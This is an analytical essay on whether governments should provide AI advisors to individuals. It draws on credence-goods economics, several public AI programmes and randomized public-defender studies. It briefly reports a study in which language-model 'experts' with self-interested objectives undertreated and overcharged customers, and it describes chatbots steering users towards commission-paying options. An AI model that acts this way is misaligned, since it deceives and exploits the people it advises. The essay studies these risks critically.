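# Publicly Provided AI Advisors as an Alternative to Commercial Ones

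## What a public AI advisor is and what it would replace

A public AI advisor is an AI system that advises individuals on their own affairs. A public body pays for it and runs it, either directly or through a contractor. A commercial AI advisor does the same job to earn revenue for a company. ChatGPT is the best-known example, and people already ask it and its competitors about leases, symptoms, debts and letters from the tax office. Governments have only begun to offer anything comparable, so the case for a public advisor relies heavily on older experience, especially with the lawyers that states have paid for decades to help people who cannot afford one.

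Suppose a man with a severe back problem applies for Supplemental Security Income, the US federal benefit for disabled and elderly people who have very little money, and the Social Security Administration turns him down. He has 60 days to appeal. Filing a new application instead looks simpler, but he could lose the months of back payments that a successful appeal would bring. He does not know this and is trying to decide whether to appeal.

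He might type the question into a commercial chatbot, which will answer within seconds. Its operator earns money from subscriptions and, in ChatGPT's case, advertising. He might try a government chatbot. Britain has GOV.UK Chat, and the United States now has America.gov, which the administration wants to make the main portal for federal services (Washenko, *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*, 2026). In that case the government that refused him is also paying for the advice. He might go to a legal aid office. If it had room for his case, a lawyer would read the medical file, notice which doctor's letter was missing and go with him to the hearing. Or he might ask nobody and let the 60 days run out. Every comparison of advisors should include that possibility. A middling advisor that answers everyone could do more good than an excellent lawyer who has to turn most callers away,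 but if the advisor wrongly talked him out of appealing, he would be no better off than if he had asked nobody.

### Loyalty, competence and access

Economists call this kind of advice a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. If the man with the bad back appeals and loses, he may never know whether the advice was poor or the case was hopeless. If the advisor tells him not to appeal and he doesn't, he won't find out whether he would have won.

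That ignorance makes a conflict of interest dangerous, because the user would struggle to notice bad advice. A conflict of interest exists when the advisor, or whoever operates it, gains from advice that is worse for the user. A company might gain by steering him to an advertiser that takes a cut of his back payments. A government saves money whenever a refused claimant gives up. Each has a reason to make the advice worse, though that doesn't prove the advice is bad.

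User alignment is the degree to which advice serves the person asking and not those who pay for or run the advisor. (AI researchers use "alignment" more broadly, for the problem of getting a system to do what people intend. Here the issue is which people.) User alignment amounts to loyalty, but the man also needs competence and access. The advisor has to know about the 60 days and the back payments, and he has to be able to reach it before the deadline, in a language he reads, on whatever phone he has. An advisor can easily meet one of these needs and not another. A devoted lawyer with a three-month waiting list can't help him in time, and a fast, fluent chatbot designed to be loyal still fails him if it invents a deadline.

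### The forms that public provision could take

An AI advisor consists of a model (the trained program that produces the text) and a service around it. The service consists of the website, the documents the model draws on, and the standing instructions the operator gives the model before a user types anything. Different parties can control each part. The main arrangements divide control as follows.

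| Form | Who trains the model | Who runs the service and writes its instructions | Who can change or end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public service on a rented commercial model | A company | The public body, within the company's terms | The company or the public body |
| Public service on an open-weight model | A company or laboratory, which then publishes the model | The public body | The public body |
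| State-trained model | The public body or public universities | The public body | The public body |
| State-funded independent body | Any of the above | The body's own board and staff | The board, or the legislature through law and budget |
| Vouchers for private services | A company | The company | The company; the government can stop paying |

Renting a model from a company is the quickest option. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, a comparison of government programmes from a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, call this outsourced provision. They credit it with speed but warn that the government comes to depend on a few firms, and that its own staff may never learn the technology well enough to write a good contract. A rented model also reflects its supplier's choices. Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their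 Values?*, argue that the public deserves a say over the values of the AI systems that governments buy. A public body can instruct a rented model to favour the claimant, but it cannot inspect how the company trained the model, and the company can alter or retire it.

An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware, avoids that last problem because the public body keeps its copy whatever the developer later decides. The model still reflects the developer's training, which the public body can adjust but not undo, and the public body has to find the machines and engineers.

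A state has the most control, and the highest costs, when it trains its own model. The usual example is Apertus, which Swiss public servants and university researchers built on existing public supercomputers with appropriately licensed data. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, admire its transparency and compliance with EU rules but concede that it "doesn't seriously compete" with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance. They also distinguish public AI from "sovereign AI", the idea that every country should invest in AI infrastructure at home. A government can spend heavily on domestic data centres without controlling any of the AI its citizens use.

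The state-funded independent body differs in kind from the other forms because it is defined by who governs the service, which leaves the choice of model open. It could rent a model, download one or train its own. The difference for the man with the bad back is that the official who refused his claim, and that official's minister, have no authority over the advisor's instructions, although the legislature still sets the budget.

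Malta has tried something close to a voucher. The Government of Malta (2026) offers a free year of either ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft's Copilot to people who complete a course of about two hours. A state agency, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, manages distribution, according to OpenAI's announcement of the partnership. The scheme widens access to a better product but changes very little for anyone worried about loyalty. The companies still run the services, and when the year ends, the user is an ordinary customer. Suzanne Kahn, in the Roosevelt Institute's *The Public Options Tool Kit* (2026), lists vouchers among the older, market-first tools that she wants public options to supplement. Following the legal scholars Ganesh Sitaraman and Anne Alstott, she defines a public option as a government programme that provides an important service at a reasonable cost and coexists with private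 providers of the same service. Under that definition, the man could use the public advisor, ChatGPT or both, and compare the answers.

Real programmes mix these forms. South Korea is about to open the most ambitious one, a free chatbot for all 52 million residents and an agent (a program that carries out tasks as well as answering questions) that finds benefits and files applications (Stan, *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*, 2026). At least half of the service must use domestic models. The Ministry of Science and ICT will run it, according to the government's announcement (*Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*, 2026), but three consortia led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, which the ministry picked from six applicants, will handle day-to-day operations. They receive 512 advanced Nvidia chips this year and government help with running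 costs later (Nam, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*, 2026). The service launches on 15 December 2026 (The Korea Herald, *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15*, 2026), so nobody can yet know how well the agent will serve a person whose application the state has refused.

### The case for public AI

Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, have argued for public AI longer and more often than most. Their *Build AI by the People, for the People* (2023) compares the AI of the late 2020s to a butler who hears every conversation, forgets nothing and secretly works for somebody else. This comparison is about loyalty and fits personal advice better than anything else in the essay, which is mostly about industrial policy. They put the computing cost of one competitive training run at upward of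 $100 million and noted that governments, like large companies, can afford that. A government would not need to own the chip factories or the data centres. They considered and rejected having it license private models, because a licence would give the public no detailed view of how the company trained the model and no control over it.

A year later, Sanders, Schneier and the lawyer Norman Eisen proposed a federal agency that would build and run general-purpose models and offer them to all US consumers at a reasonable price (*How public AI can strengthen democracy*, 2024). They suggest an agency on the scale of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion in 2023. Private firms would still operate, but they would have to match the public model on price, quality and ethical practice to win customers. This competition could benefit even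 people who never use the public service, provided the service is good enough to draw customers away from private firms.

In *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023), written for AI researchers, Vincent, Bau and colleagues define public AI as publicly accessible models that governments or other public bodies fund, provision and govern. They suggest it could be a public option like public banking, a national agency like a health service, or a set of library-like organisations that help people use a variety of models. They think its main advantage over regulation is that governments would learn things from building and running AI that they can't learn from writing rules alone. The biggest risk they see is that public AI becomes irrelevant because private products are better. A public body that offers a service may also have to answer for its mistakes in court. Regulators don't face this risk,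 and it would be especially serious for anyone giving legal or medical advice.

Others define the idea more loosely. The Mozilla Foundation's *Public AI* (2024) describes an "ecosystem" of initiatives that promote public goods, public orientation and public use, so non-profit laboratories count as well as governments. Nik Marda, who leads Mozilla's technical work on AI governance, told Tech Brew (2024) that the aim was "a meaningful public counterpoint to the private AI ecosystem". *Policy 101*, by Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir at Harvard's Ash Center, recommends publicly owned computing, data and models, and more technical staff inside government.

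### Objections: lag, waste and politics

Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues against public AI in the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026). He points to the failed launch of Healthcare.gov, the US health insurance website, and to the billions of dollars the tax authority needed to replace obsolete systems, and predicts that a government AI "would be obsolete before it was finished". He also expects it to be expensive, because the state would have to bid against the richest companies in history for engineers and chips while legislators fought over where to put the data centres. He argues that it would be political too, because whoever held power could decide how much weight the model gave to the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times*. Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure, writes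 in *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024) that most papers by advocates of public AI take the government's point of view and describe the industry as it used to be.

The complaints about lag and cost apply mainly to state-trained models, and Apertus's performance supports them. They apply less to a public body that rents or downloads a model, because someone else has paid for the training. They still apply in part, because a public advisor needs a working website whatever model it uses, and Healthcare.gov failed as a website.

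Political influence is harder to avoid, since a government can easily rewrite the instructions of any service it runs directly. Advocates of public AI recognize this. Sanders and his co-authors wrote in 2024 that an essential technology cannot be "uprooted and replanted every four to eight years". Kahn warns that a corrupt administration can exploit public options for its own enrichment between elections, and wants safeguards that survive a change of leadership. *AI in Government*, an essay on Schneier's website, treats Elon Musk's time at the Department of Government Efficiency as a case of government AI that did more to consolidate power than to benefit the public. The refused claimant faces a more mundane danger than a slanted choice of newspapers, because a government of any party that wanted to spend less on disability benefits would have a motive to make its advisor less encouraging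 about appeals.

*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues against relying on regulation of commercial AI alone, because regulation can curb harmful behaviour but does little to guarantee that everyone has access. That seems right, but a strict rule against disloyal advice, enforceable against companies, might still do more for the man with the bad back than a public chatbot would.

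Few writers on public AI discuss how it would advise a person appealing a benefit decision. Sitaraman and Parek's survey deals mostly with supercomputers, datasets, research networks and models, and the Ash Center's recommendations have the same focus. Sanders, Schneier and Eisen would have the government offer basic chatbots but leave customised assistants and specialised-knowledge systems, which would roughly include advice on a benefit appeal, to private firms. Governments that rent commercial models often do so for their own employees. On 4 December 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Expanding AI access for California's public servants*, an agreement covering state and local staff. Californians are to benefit indirectly, through faster processing of applications. South Korea's benefits agent is an exception to this focus on government staff.

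### Public defence and legal aid

The closest precedent for public advice to individuals is the lawyer whom the state pays to defend someone it is prosecuting. Since *Gideon v. Wainwright* in 1963, the US Supreme Court has required states to provide a lawyer for people who face serious criminal charges and cannot afford one. Many states and counties run public defender offices, whose lawyers earn the same salary however many cases arrive. Others rely on assigned counsel, private lawyers whom a judge or an administrator appoints and whom the state pays either by the hour, often up to a cap, or a flat fee per case. Some contract with a lawyer or firm to take a court's cases for a fixed sum. Places with a public defender office usually need outside lawyers too, because one office cannot properly represent two defendants who blame each other. Hourly pay gives lawyers an incentive to work longer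 on a case, while a flat fee gives them an incentive to finish early because every further hour is unpaid.

Civil legal aid covers matters such as eviction, debt and refused benefits. Americans have no general right to a lawyer in these cases, so legal aid offices choose whom to help. Congress funds the Legal Services Corporation, a non-profit it created in 1974, which makes grants to independent local organisations with salaried lawyers. Most of their clients have incomes below 125 percent of the federal poverty line. In England and Wales, the Legal Aid Agency, part of the Ministry of Justice, pays private firms and charities under contract, often with a fixed fee per case. Parliament removed most benefits advice from that scheme in 2013, so people refused benefits there are now likely to get help from a charity or go without.

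A public AI advisor would closely resemble a public defender. In both cases, the client cannot judge the work and does not pay for it, and the party that does pay is often the opponent. If a government paid an AI company a fixed sum per citizen, the company would have the same reason as a flat-fee lawyer to keep the work short, because longer and more careful answers use more computing. But a public defender owes a personal duty to each client and can lose a licence for betraying it, whereas no AI model holds a licence, and an operator can change the advice that every user receives by editing one set of instructions. An AI service can also handle another conversation at very little cost, while another client takes a lawyer hours or weeks.

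## What economic theory predicts about public and private advisors

Economists usually explain bad advice by what the advisor gains from giving it. Suppose the man with the bad back has two options. Option A, appealing the refusal, is worth 100 to him after allowing for the chance that he loses. Option B, filing a new application through a claims company, is worth 70, because he would give up the back payments. The claims company pays the advisor, whether a person or a program, 20 for each customer referred.

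Let w be the weight the advisor puts on the man's benefit relative to its own income. At w = 0 it cares only about its income, and at w = 1 it values his money as much as its own. Sending him to B costs him 30 and earns the advisor 20, so it recommends B whenever 30w is less than 20, which means whenever w is below two-thirds. An advisor with w = 0.6 cares about him a good deal but still recommends B, because it counts his loss as 18 against a commission of 20.

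Now a public body hires the same advisor on a salary and forbids commissions. The advisor no longer earns anything by recommending B, so it will recommend A if it knows that A is better. Suppose it finds the case for an appeal half the time by looking quickly at the refusal letter, and otherwise suggests B. Reading the whole medical file raises the chance to 90 percent but takes time and trouble that the advisor values at 10. The man would gain 0.4 × 30 = 12 on average, so the reading is worth doing. But the advisor values that gain at only 0.6 × 12 = 7.2, and its salary is the same either way, so it skips the file. The man can expect 85, compared with 70 under commission and 97 with careful advice.

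So far the public body has had no stake in his choice. But appeals cost the government money, so the government could impose a loss of 20 on the advisor whenever a client claims A, perhaps by cutting the office's budget. That loss is larger than the 18 at which the advisor values the man's interests, so it steers him to B, as it did for the claims company.

In general, an advisor recommends the worse option when s > wL. Here L is the user's loss from taking that option, and s is the side payment, meaning whatever the advisor gains, or avoids losing, when the user takes it. Side payments count the same whoever they come from, so an advertising fee and a threatened budget cut both add to s. A salary protects the user only from side payments that the employer forbids, and the employer may make side payments itself.

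A seller pays commission out of its profit, but when a benefit goes unclaimed, the government saves the amount the claimant loses. If the advisor's budget covers a share k of the cost of successful claims, then s = kL and the condition becomes k > w, whatever the size of the claim. An advisor with w = 0.6 would stay loyal unless its budget covered more than 60 percent of the cost. Few governments would charge so much of the cost to an advice budget, but they could get the same effect by threatening something else the advisor values, such as a manager's job.

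### Why customers do not put a stop to it

In most markets, a seller who prescribed unnecessary work would lose customers. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, argued informally that this may not happen with credence goods, a term they coined for services such as repairs and medical treatment. Because it is cheaper to have the same person diagnose the problem and fix it, they argued, competing sellers would go on prescribing work that solves the problem but isn't necessary. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, later modeled two repair shops that charge the same hourly price and have queues of different lengths, with customers able to seek a second opinion at some cost. The model has no equilibrium without fraud, although Chiu and Karni caution that it does not describe every credence good.

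Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, are more optimistic about markets. They distinguish undertreatment (too little work to solve the problem), overtreatment (more work than it needs) and overcharging (billing for work nobody did). They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to have one of seven major operations. But they show that experts will commit to prices that make honesty pay if three conditions hold. Customers must be alike. Getting diagnosis and treatment together must be so much cheaper that customers stay with whoever diagnosed them. Finally, either the customer must be able to verify which treatment the expert provided, or the expert must be liable if it proves inadequate.

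Personal advice meets these conditions poorly. Claimants' cases vary widely, the man cannot check whether anyone read his file, and he would struggle to prove what he lost by not appealing. Dulleck and Kerschbamer also leave out hidden effort in diagnosis because they consider it not specific to credence goods, but the salaried advisor withheld this kind of effort.

An advisor that sells only advice avoids the problem Darby and Karni described, since it gains nothing from unnecessary repairs. Keeping doctors and pharmacies separate works on the same principle. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) similarly argues that a general-purpose AI assistant comparing several brands may have no reason to favour any one merchant's revenue. In that case s is zero, and a commercial advisor can be as loyal as a public one. Commissions give the advisor an interest in what the user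 buys. Advertising can too, though *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Microsoft state that sponsored content should not influence ordinary answers.

### What commissions do to doubtful cases

The worked example assumes that the advisor knows which option is better. Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, model an advisor who has only a probability q that product A suits the customer, while two firms compete to influence the recommendation. The advisor recommends A when q is at least

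q* = 1/2 − (f_A − f_B) / 2W

where f_A and f_B are the two commissions and W is the value the advisor places on a suitable match. With the figures above, W is 0.6 × 30 = 18. A commission of 20 on B alone pushes the cutoff past certainty, so the advisor never recommends A. A commission of 9 puts it at 0.75, and the advisor recommends A only when at least 75 percent sure. So a payment too small to change the advice in a clear case still tips the doubtful ones, and people tend to seek advice when a case is doubtful.

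Inderst and Ottaviani give three possible sources for W: fines for unsuitable advice, fear of losing a licence and the business that goes with it, and professional concern for the customer. *Vague lies and lax standards of proof* (Drugov and Troya-Martinez, 2018) identifies a weakness in fines. In its model, a seller who biases advice also makes it vaguer, and both problems get worse when the authority must meet a stricter standard of proof. If a chatbot told the man that an appeal "may not suit everyone", a regulator would struggle to prove the answer false.

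If the two firms have equal costs, they pay equal commissions and the advice is unbiased, however little the advisor cares about the customer. Forcing the advisor to disclose commissions lowers them, but it can reduce efficiency when one firm has lower costs, because disclosure cuts that firm's commission the most. These results depend on customers understanding how commissions affect the advice and on both options having a sponsor. The second assumption often fails in personal advice. Nobody pays a commission when someone appeals a benefit decision or keeps their money in the bank, and the main model rules out cases in which the customer should buy nothing. When only one option has a sponsor, there is no rival commission to balance that sponsor's.

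### Why a salary does not buy care

The public body could pay the salaried advisor a bonus to read the file. In the example, just over 7 for each client correctly directed to A would be enough, because 0.4 × (18 + 7) = 10. But the public body sees only what the advisor recommended, not whether the recommendation was right. If it pays for every recommendation to appeal, the advisor can collect the bonus by telling everyone to appeal, including people who would do better with a new application.

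Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that the harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the rewards should be for other parts that compete with it for the worker's time. Their main example is a teacher who is paid according to test scores and therefore drills for the test and neglects curiosity and clear writing. A fixed wage can be the best contract even when some of the work can be measured well. An advice office can easily track conversations and waiting times but not correct answers, so paying it by the conversation would lead to more conversations and less reading. The flat fees that some states pay defence lawyers have the same flaw.

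They also show that an employer can use restrictions in place of rewards. When it cannot measure good work, it should limit what else the worker may do on the job, so a salary should come with a ban on commissions. They cite evidence that electronics firms tend to employ their own sales staff, rather than independent representatives, when parts of the work are hard to measure. But a fixed wage works well only if people do a reasonable amount of careful work without extra pay, which the advisor in the example does not do.

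An employer can also look for people who care more. At w = 0.9 the advisor values the man's gain from careful reading at 10.8, so it reads the file without a bonus, and no side payment below 27 will turn it against him. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, model organisations whose staff believe in the mission, such as schools and hospitals. In their basic case, the best bonus is half the difference between what success is worth to the employer and what it is worth to the worker. The worker's effort, which sets the chance of success, equals the bonus plus what success is worth to them. If success is worth 0.5 to the employer and 0.1 to the worker, the bonus is 0.2 and the chance of success is 30 percent. If the worker values success at 0.4 instead, the bonus falls to 0.05 and the chance of success rises to 45 percent.

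Besley and Ghatak's model assumes that employers can see who is motivated and by what, but an interviewer at an advice office may not be able to tell. An official who joined the benefits agency to protect public money from weak claims may be highly motivated and still put little weight on a claimant's interests. Besley and Ghatak also predict that staff will work less hard when an election brings in a government with a different mission, or when a donor attaches conditions that change what the organisation does. Over time the organisation can recruit people who share the new mission, but this doesn't help clients who relied on the old one.

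### Ownership, and a government with its own interests

Contractors provide many public services, and will provide South Korea's chatbot. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should run a service itself. It assumes that no contract can specify quality completely, and that whoever runs the service can put effort into cutting costs, which usually harms quality, or into improving quality. Let c(e) be the saving from an amount e of cost-cutting effort and b(e) the damage to quality. The best level of cost-cutting for society is where c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, so that the saving from a little more effort, minus the damage, just covers the cost of that effort. A private contractor ignores the damage and continues until c′(e) = 1, and so cuts too much. It also improves quality too little, because it has to negotiate payment for each improvement and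 gets only half the value.

A public employee needs permission to cut costs or improve quality. That prevents reckless cuts, but the employee keeps at most half the gains from either change, and less if someone else could take over the job. Costs are therefore always lower under private provision, while quality may be higher or lower. Public provision does best when the harm from cost cuts is nearly as large as the savings, and either quality improvements matter little or public employees have almost as much reason as contractors to make them.

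An AI contractor would have many ways to cut quality without breaching its contract, such as using a smaller model or having the model check fewer documents. Hart and colleagues assume in their main analysis that cuts never do more harm than they save, but skipping the medical file saves 10 and does the man 12 worth of harm. That favours public provision. But AI is also improving quickly, and the value of improvements favours private provision. Their model therefore doesn't settle which is better for advisors. They say it gives no clear answer for schools either, unless competition is taken into account.

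Contracts can also be hard to enforce. Their example is ESMOR, a company that ran an immigration detention centre in New Jersey. ESMOR sometimes violated its contract and told its guards not to share information with the immigration officials working there, and the immigration service did not do what it could to enforce the contract. A benefits agency that rents a chatbot would have even less information about whether the company was keeping to its contract, because no official sits in on the conversations.

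The model depends on two assumptions that are doubtful for advice. It assumes that officials can see the damage from a cut even if they couldn't prove it in court, but bad advice may go unnoticed by everyone. It also assumes that the government wants what is best for society. Hart and colleagues relax the second assumption to consider corruption, which leads to too much privatisation because politicians can extract larger bribes from a sale, and patronage, which leads to too many public jobs. They don't consider a government that is the user's opponent. An official who wants fewer appeals has no reason to block a change that makes the advisor less encouraging, so the need for permission no longer protects the man. Hiring a contractor would not help him either, since the same government writes and renews the contract. The theory points towards an advice body that does not bear the cost of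 successful claims and does not answer to the officials who do.

### When the advisor is software

An AI model isn't paid and doesn't get tired reading medical files. It still has something like a w, because its training and instructions determine how much weight its answers give to the user's interests. Other people choose that weight, so the condition s > wL applies to the company that trains the model, the operator that configures it and the funder that can replace either.

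*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) tested how experts' objectives affect their honesty in simulated credence-goods markets, with language models playing both experts and customers. Expert models with a self-interested objective always undertreated and overcharged, while objectives based on fairness or on everyone's total payoff shifted them towards honest treatment. Customers could not see the objective and assumed the worst, and without outside rules no transaction succeeded. A public body could publish its advisor's instructions, which a human advisor cannot do with their motives, but the instructions would not reveal everything the model learned in training.

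Steering can also arise without anyone ordering it. *TourMart* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI travel agents for commission steering, explains that companies often test two versions of a service and keep the one that produces more bookings. This test cannot distinguish a better recommendation from a push towards a hotel that pays more commission. A benefits agency could make the same mistake by keeping whichever version of its chatbot led to fewer appeals. Internal rules against steering don't solve this, because outsiders cannot check them and they can stop working unnoticed when the model changes. Checking answers for accuracy isn't enough either. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that a balanced, factually correct answer can still lead the user to a commercially favoured action. For example, advice to check reviews before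 buying might be neutral, or it might promote a particular review site.

Software changes the problem of effort more than the problem of loyalty. An AI needs more computing to diagnose carefully, and the operator pays for it. If computing cut the cost of reading the file from 10 to 5, an operator with w = 0.6 would pay it, because it values the man's gain at 7.2. But cheaper computing doesn't reduce a commission of 20 or a threat to the budget. Software also eases Holmstrom and Milgrom's measurement problem a little, because an operator can run the same test case through the advisor a thousand times, though somebody still has to know the right answer.

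An AI advisor depends less on motivated staff, which removes a safeguard. Besley and Ghatak treat public employees' resistance to change mainly as a cost, but it can also protect clients. A minister who wanted to discourage appeals would face objections, resignations and deliberate delays from an office full of lawyers who believe in their clients. With an AI advisor, only the people who maintain it would be in a position to object.

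### A public option as a competitor

Sanders, Schneier and Eisen hoped that a public model would force private firms to improve. In the worked example, suppose the commercial advisor has a chance p of losing the man's future business, worth V, if it steers him to B. It now steers him there only if 20 > 18 + pV, so an expected loss of just over 2 is enough to deter it. For an operator with no concern for him, the expected loss would have to be 20. A free public advisor raises p because he can get a second opinion in a minute and switch if he doesn't like the commercial advisor.

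This works only if he can tell who is right. Hart and colleagues expect competition to do less for hospitals than for schools because patients often cannot tell when a hospital has skimped on their care. Two conflicting answers would at least alert the man that something needs checking, and they would be most useful when the advisors have different conflicts of interest. The claims company has no influence over the public advisor, and the benefits agency has none over ChatGPT. On whether to appeal, the commercial advisor may well serve his interests better, and competition would then discipline the public one. But if the public service rented the same model as its rival, both might make the same mistake, and he would be more reassured by their agreement than he should be.

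A fallback can be valuable even to people who pay for something better. *Monetizing Intelligence* models a company that offers several tiers of an AI service, with advertising in the cheaper ones. When advertising badly degrades those tiers, higher-paying users lose their fallback, and the company can keep more of the value. By the same logic, a decent public advisor would be a fallback that no company could degrade. In the model, limiting advertising also improves answers for users but leaves less money to fund quality, and up to a point the improvement outweighs the lost funding. A public option that took a large share of the market could likewise reduce what its rivals spend on quality.

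Some users would not compare at all. If careful users moved to the public service, commercial operators would be left with more trusting customers. In Drugov and Troya-Martinez's model, a larger share of credulous customers makes advice more biased and vaguer. Sellers would also adapt. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) simulates a market in which two sellers set complicated prices and an AI buyer chooses between them. The buyer's design changes the sellers' pricing incentives, so greater accuracy does not necessarily bring an equal gain for consumers.

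Hart and colleagues note that publicly owned providers can also compete with one another. Besley and Ghatak find that organisations do better work when each can choose its own mission and attract people who share it. A disability charity and a tenants' union could each run an AI advisor with public money, and users could choose the one they trusted. But the same legislature might still fund both, and could cut both budgets in a single vote.

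## Studies that assign lawyers at random

In theory, a salaried advisor has no reason to rush a case and no reason to work hard on it. Researchers can see what happens in practice in some American courts, which pay both salaried public defenders and private assigned counsel to represent poor defendants and divide the cases between them by rotation.

Unless lawyers are assigned at random, differences in their results partly reflect differences in their clients. In *Make or Buy?* (2022), Shem-Tov studied everyone in San Francisco who had a publicly paid lawyer between 2006 and 2016. Before any adjustment, the public defender's clients received prison terms about 33 percent shorter than those of assigned counsel's clients. But the defender's office takes most of the ordinary cases, and assigned counsel get a disproportionate share of serious ones. The gap fell to about 19 percent after Shem-Tov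 adjusted for charges, criminal records and demographics. Among codefendants in the same case, who were assigned lawyers more or less by chance, it was about 10 percent, so about two-thirds of the original gap was not due to the lawyers.

Statistical adjustment can only account for recorded differences between cases. Court records list the charge and the defendant's age, but not whether the main witness is believable or whether the defendant turns up to meetings. If a clerk assigns lawyers by rotation, both groups of lawyers should get about the same share of cases with unconvincing witnesses, so a large enough difference in results can be attributed to the lawyers.

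### Philadelphia's one-in-five rule

Until 1993, Philadelphia's public defender, a non-profit called the Defender Association, represented nearly every poor defendant in the city except those charged with murder, for whom judges appointed private lawyers. That April, a clerk began using a log to assign every fifth poor murder defendant to the Association, and judges continued to appoint private lawyers for the rest. The county paid for both kinds of lawyer.

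Anderson and Heaton, in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (2012), obtained records of 3,412 people charged with murder between 1994 and 2005. They excluded people who could afford a lawyer or had incomplete records, which left 3,157. The clerk had sent 480 of these to the Defender Association. Those 480 and the rest had similar ages, neighbourhoods and criminal records. There were a few differences, such as fewer weapons charges among the defenders' clients, but no more than chance would produce across that many comparisons.

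Defendants did not always keep the lawyer they drew. Only 59.2 percent of those sent to the Association still had one of its lawyers at their formal arraignment. Some had found the money to hire a lawyer, and the Association had to give up other cases, for example because it had once represented a witness. In the other group, 15.5 percent ended up with a defender, many because the Association was given their cases to replace those that had left it. Comparing defendants by the lawyer they ended up with would bring back the problem that random assignment was meant to solve, because the defendants who switched were not typical.

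Anderson and Heaton therefore compared people by the lawyer they drew and then scaled up the result:

effect of having a defender = (difference in outcomes between the two draws) / (difference in the share who had a defender)

Of the people who drew assigned counsel, 26.2 percent received life sentences, compared with 19.5 percent of those who drew the Association, a difference of 6.7 percentage points. Drawing the Association raised the share of people with a defender by 43.7 points, so the estimated effect of having a defender is to reduce the chance of a life sentence by 6.7 / 0.437, or about 15 points. This estimate assumes that the draw affected sentences only by changing who represented the defendant, and it applies to the people whose lawyer the draw determined.

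With further adjustments for the defendant and the charges, the effect on life sentences was 16 points, a reduction of 62 percent. Murder convictions fell by 11 points, or 19 percent. Expected time in prison fell by 2.6 years, or 24 percent. (Anderson and Heaton estimated time served from national records of prisoners with similar ages and sentences.)

The life-sentence result is much more reliable than the murder-conviction result. It holds with and without the adjustments, and also among codefendants in the same case. The murder-conviction result shrinks to 5 points without the adjustments, which could easily be chance, and even the adjusted figure is not statistically significant after a standard correction for testing many outcomes at once. About 80 percent of defendants in both groups were convicted of something, with no clear difference between the groups. Death sentences were too rare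 for the data to show an effect either way.

The defenders' clients were convicted about as often as assigned counsel's, but far fewer of them got life sentences. They were 21 points more likely to plead guilty. Anderson and Heaton think the sentences differed because defenders persuaded more clients to accept a lesser charge, while assigned counsel took more cases to trial without winning many more acquittals. In Pennsylvania a life sentence carries no possibility of parole, so the advice to take a plea may have been the most valuable thing a client received. Clients can't have welcomed that advice, and a lawyer who wanted to please them would have been slow to give it.

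The usual method, adjusting for recorded differences, would have missed much of this effect in Philadelphia. When Anderson and Heaton used it and ignored the random assignment, they found no effect on murder convictions and only a 5-point reduction in life sentences. In San Francisco, the same sort of adjustment made the defenders look more effective than they were.

### Pay, preparation and teams

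To find out why the defenders did better, Anderson and Heaton interviewed thirteen lawyers who took appointments, four current or former defenders, and three judges. Anderson had worked for the Defender Association, in a unit that handled federal death penalty appeals. This could have influenced the interviews, though it could hardly have affected a clerk's log.

Assigned counsel received $1,333 to prepare a case that ended before trial and $2,000 for one that went to trial. They also earned $200 for a day in court of up to three hours and $400 for a longer one. Five full days of trial therefore paid as much as all the preparation, however long it took. The people interviewed said that many good lawyers refused the work at these rates, and that those who accepted took on too many cases and prepared them thinly. Lawyers received nothing extra for visiting a client and his family, though it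 can take many visits to persuade a frightened young man to plead guilty.

The defenders were salaried and worked in pairs from the start of every murder case. Their unit had about ten lawyers, three investigators and three mitigation specialists, often social workers, who look into a defendant's life for reasons to show leniency. It could hire expert witnesses from its own funds. Most assigned counsel worked alone and had to ask a judge for money to hire an expert. The judges sometimes refused, and they also chose which lawyers to appoint. A colleague who knows the file can point out when a lawyer has come to think a case is stronger than it is, which one assigned lawyer called "defense lawyer syndrome."

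Some assigned counsel disagreed with this account. They thought they were at least as good in court as the defenders, whom they called elitist, and objected that the defenders visited clients repeatedly to talk them into pleading guilty. One thought that time with the client was "highly overrated". But those who defended the system admitted that its fees made thorough preparation economically irrational.

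The interviews can't show how much salaries, teams and money for experts each contributed, because Philadelphia's defenders had all three. Anderson and Heaton also lacked the data to work out what the Association spent per case, so some of its advantage may simply come from a larger budget.

### Federal courts and San Francisco

Federal courts pay their assigned counsel, known as panel attorneys, by the hour. Each district decides every year what share of cases they will get and assigns the cases at random. To check that assignment was random, Iyengar (2007), in *An Analysis of the Performance of Federal Indigent Defense Counsel*, tested whether a defendant's race, age, sex or charge predicted the type of lawyer, and excluded the districts and years in which they did. That left about 50,000 cases from 51 districts between 1997 and 2001. Defendants with panel attorneys were more likely to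 be convicted than those with public defenders, and their expected sentences were nearly eight months longer. Anderson and Heaton, using one of her tables, calculate a smaller gap in sentences of 4.75 months, or 16 percent.

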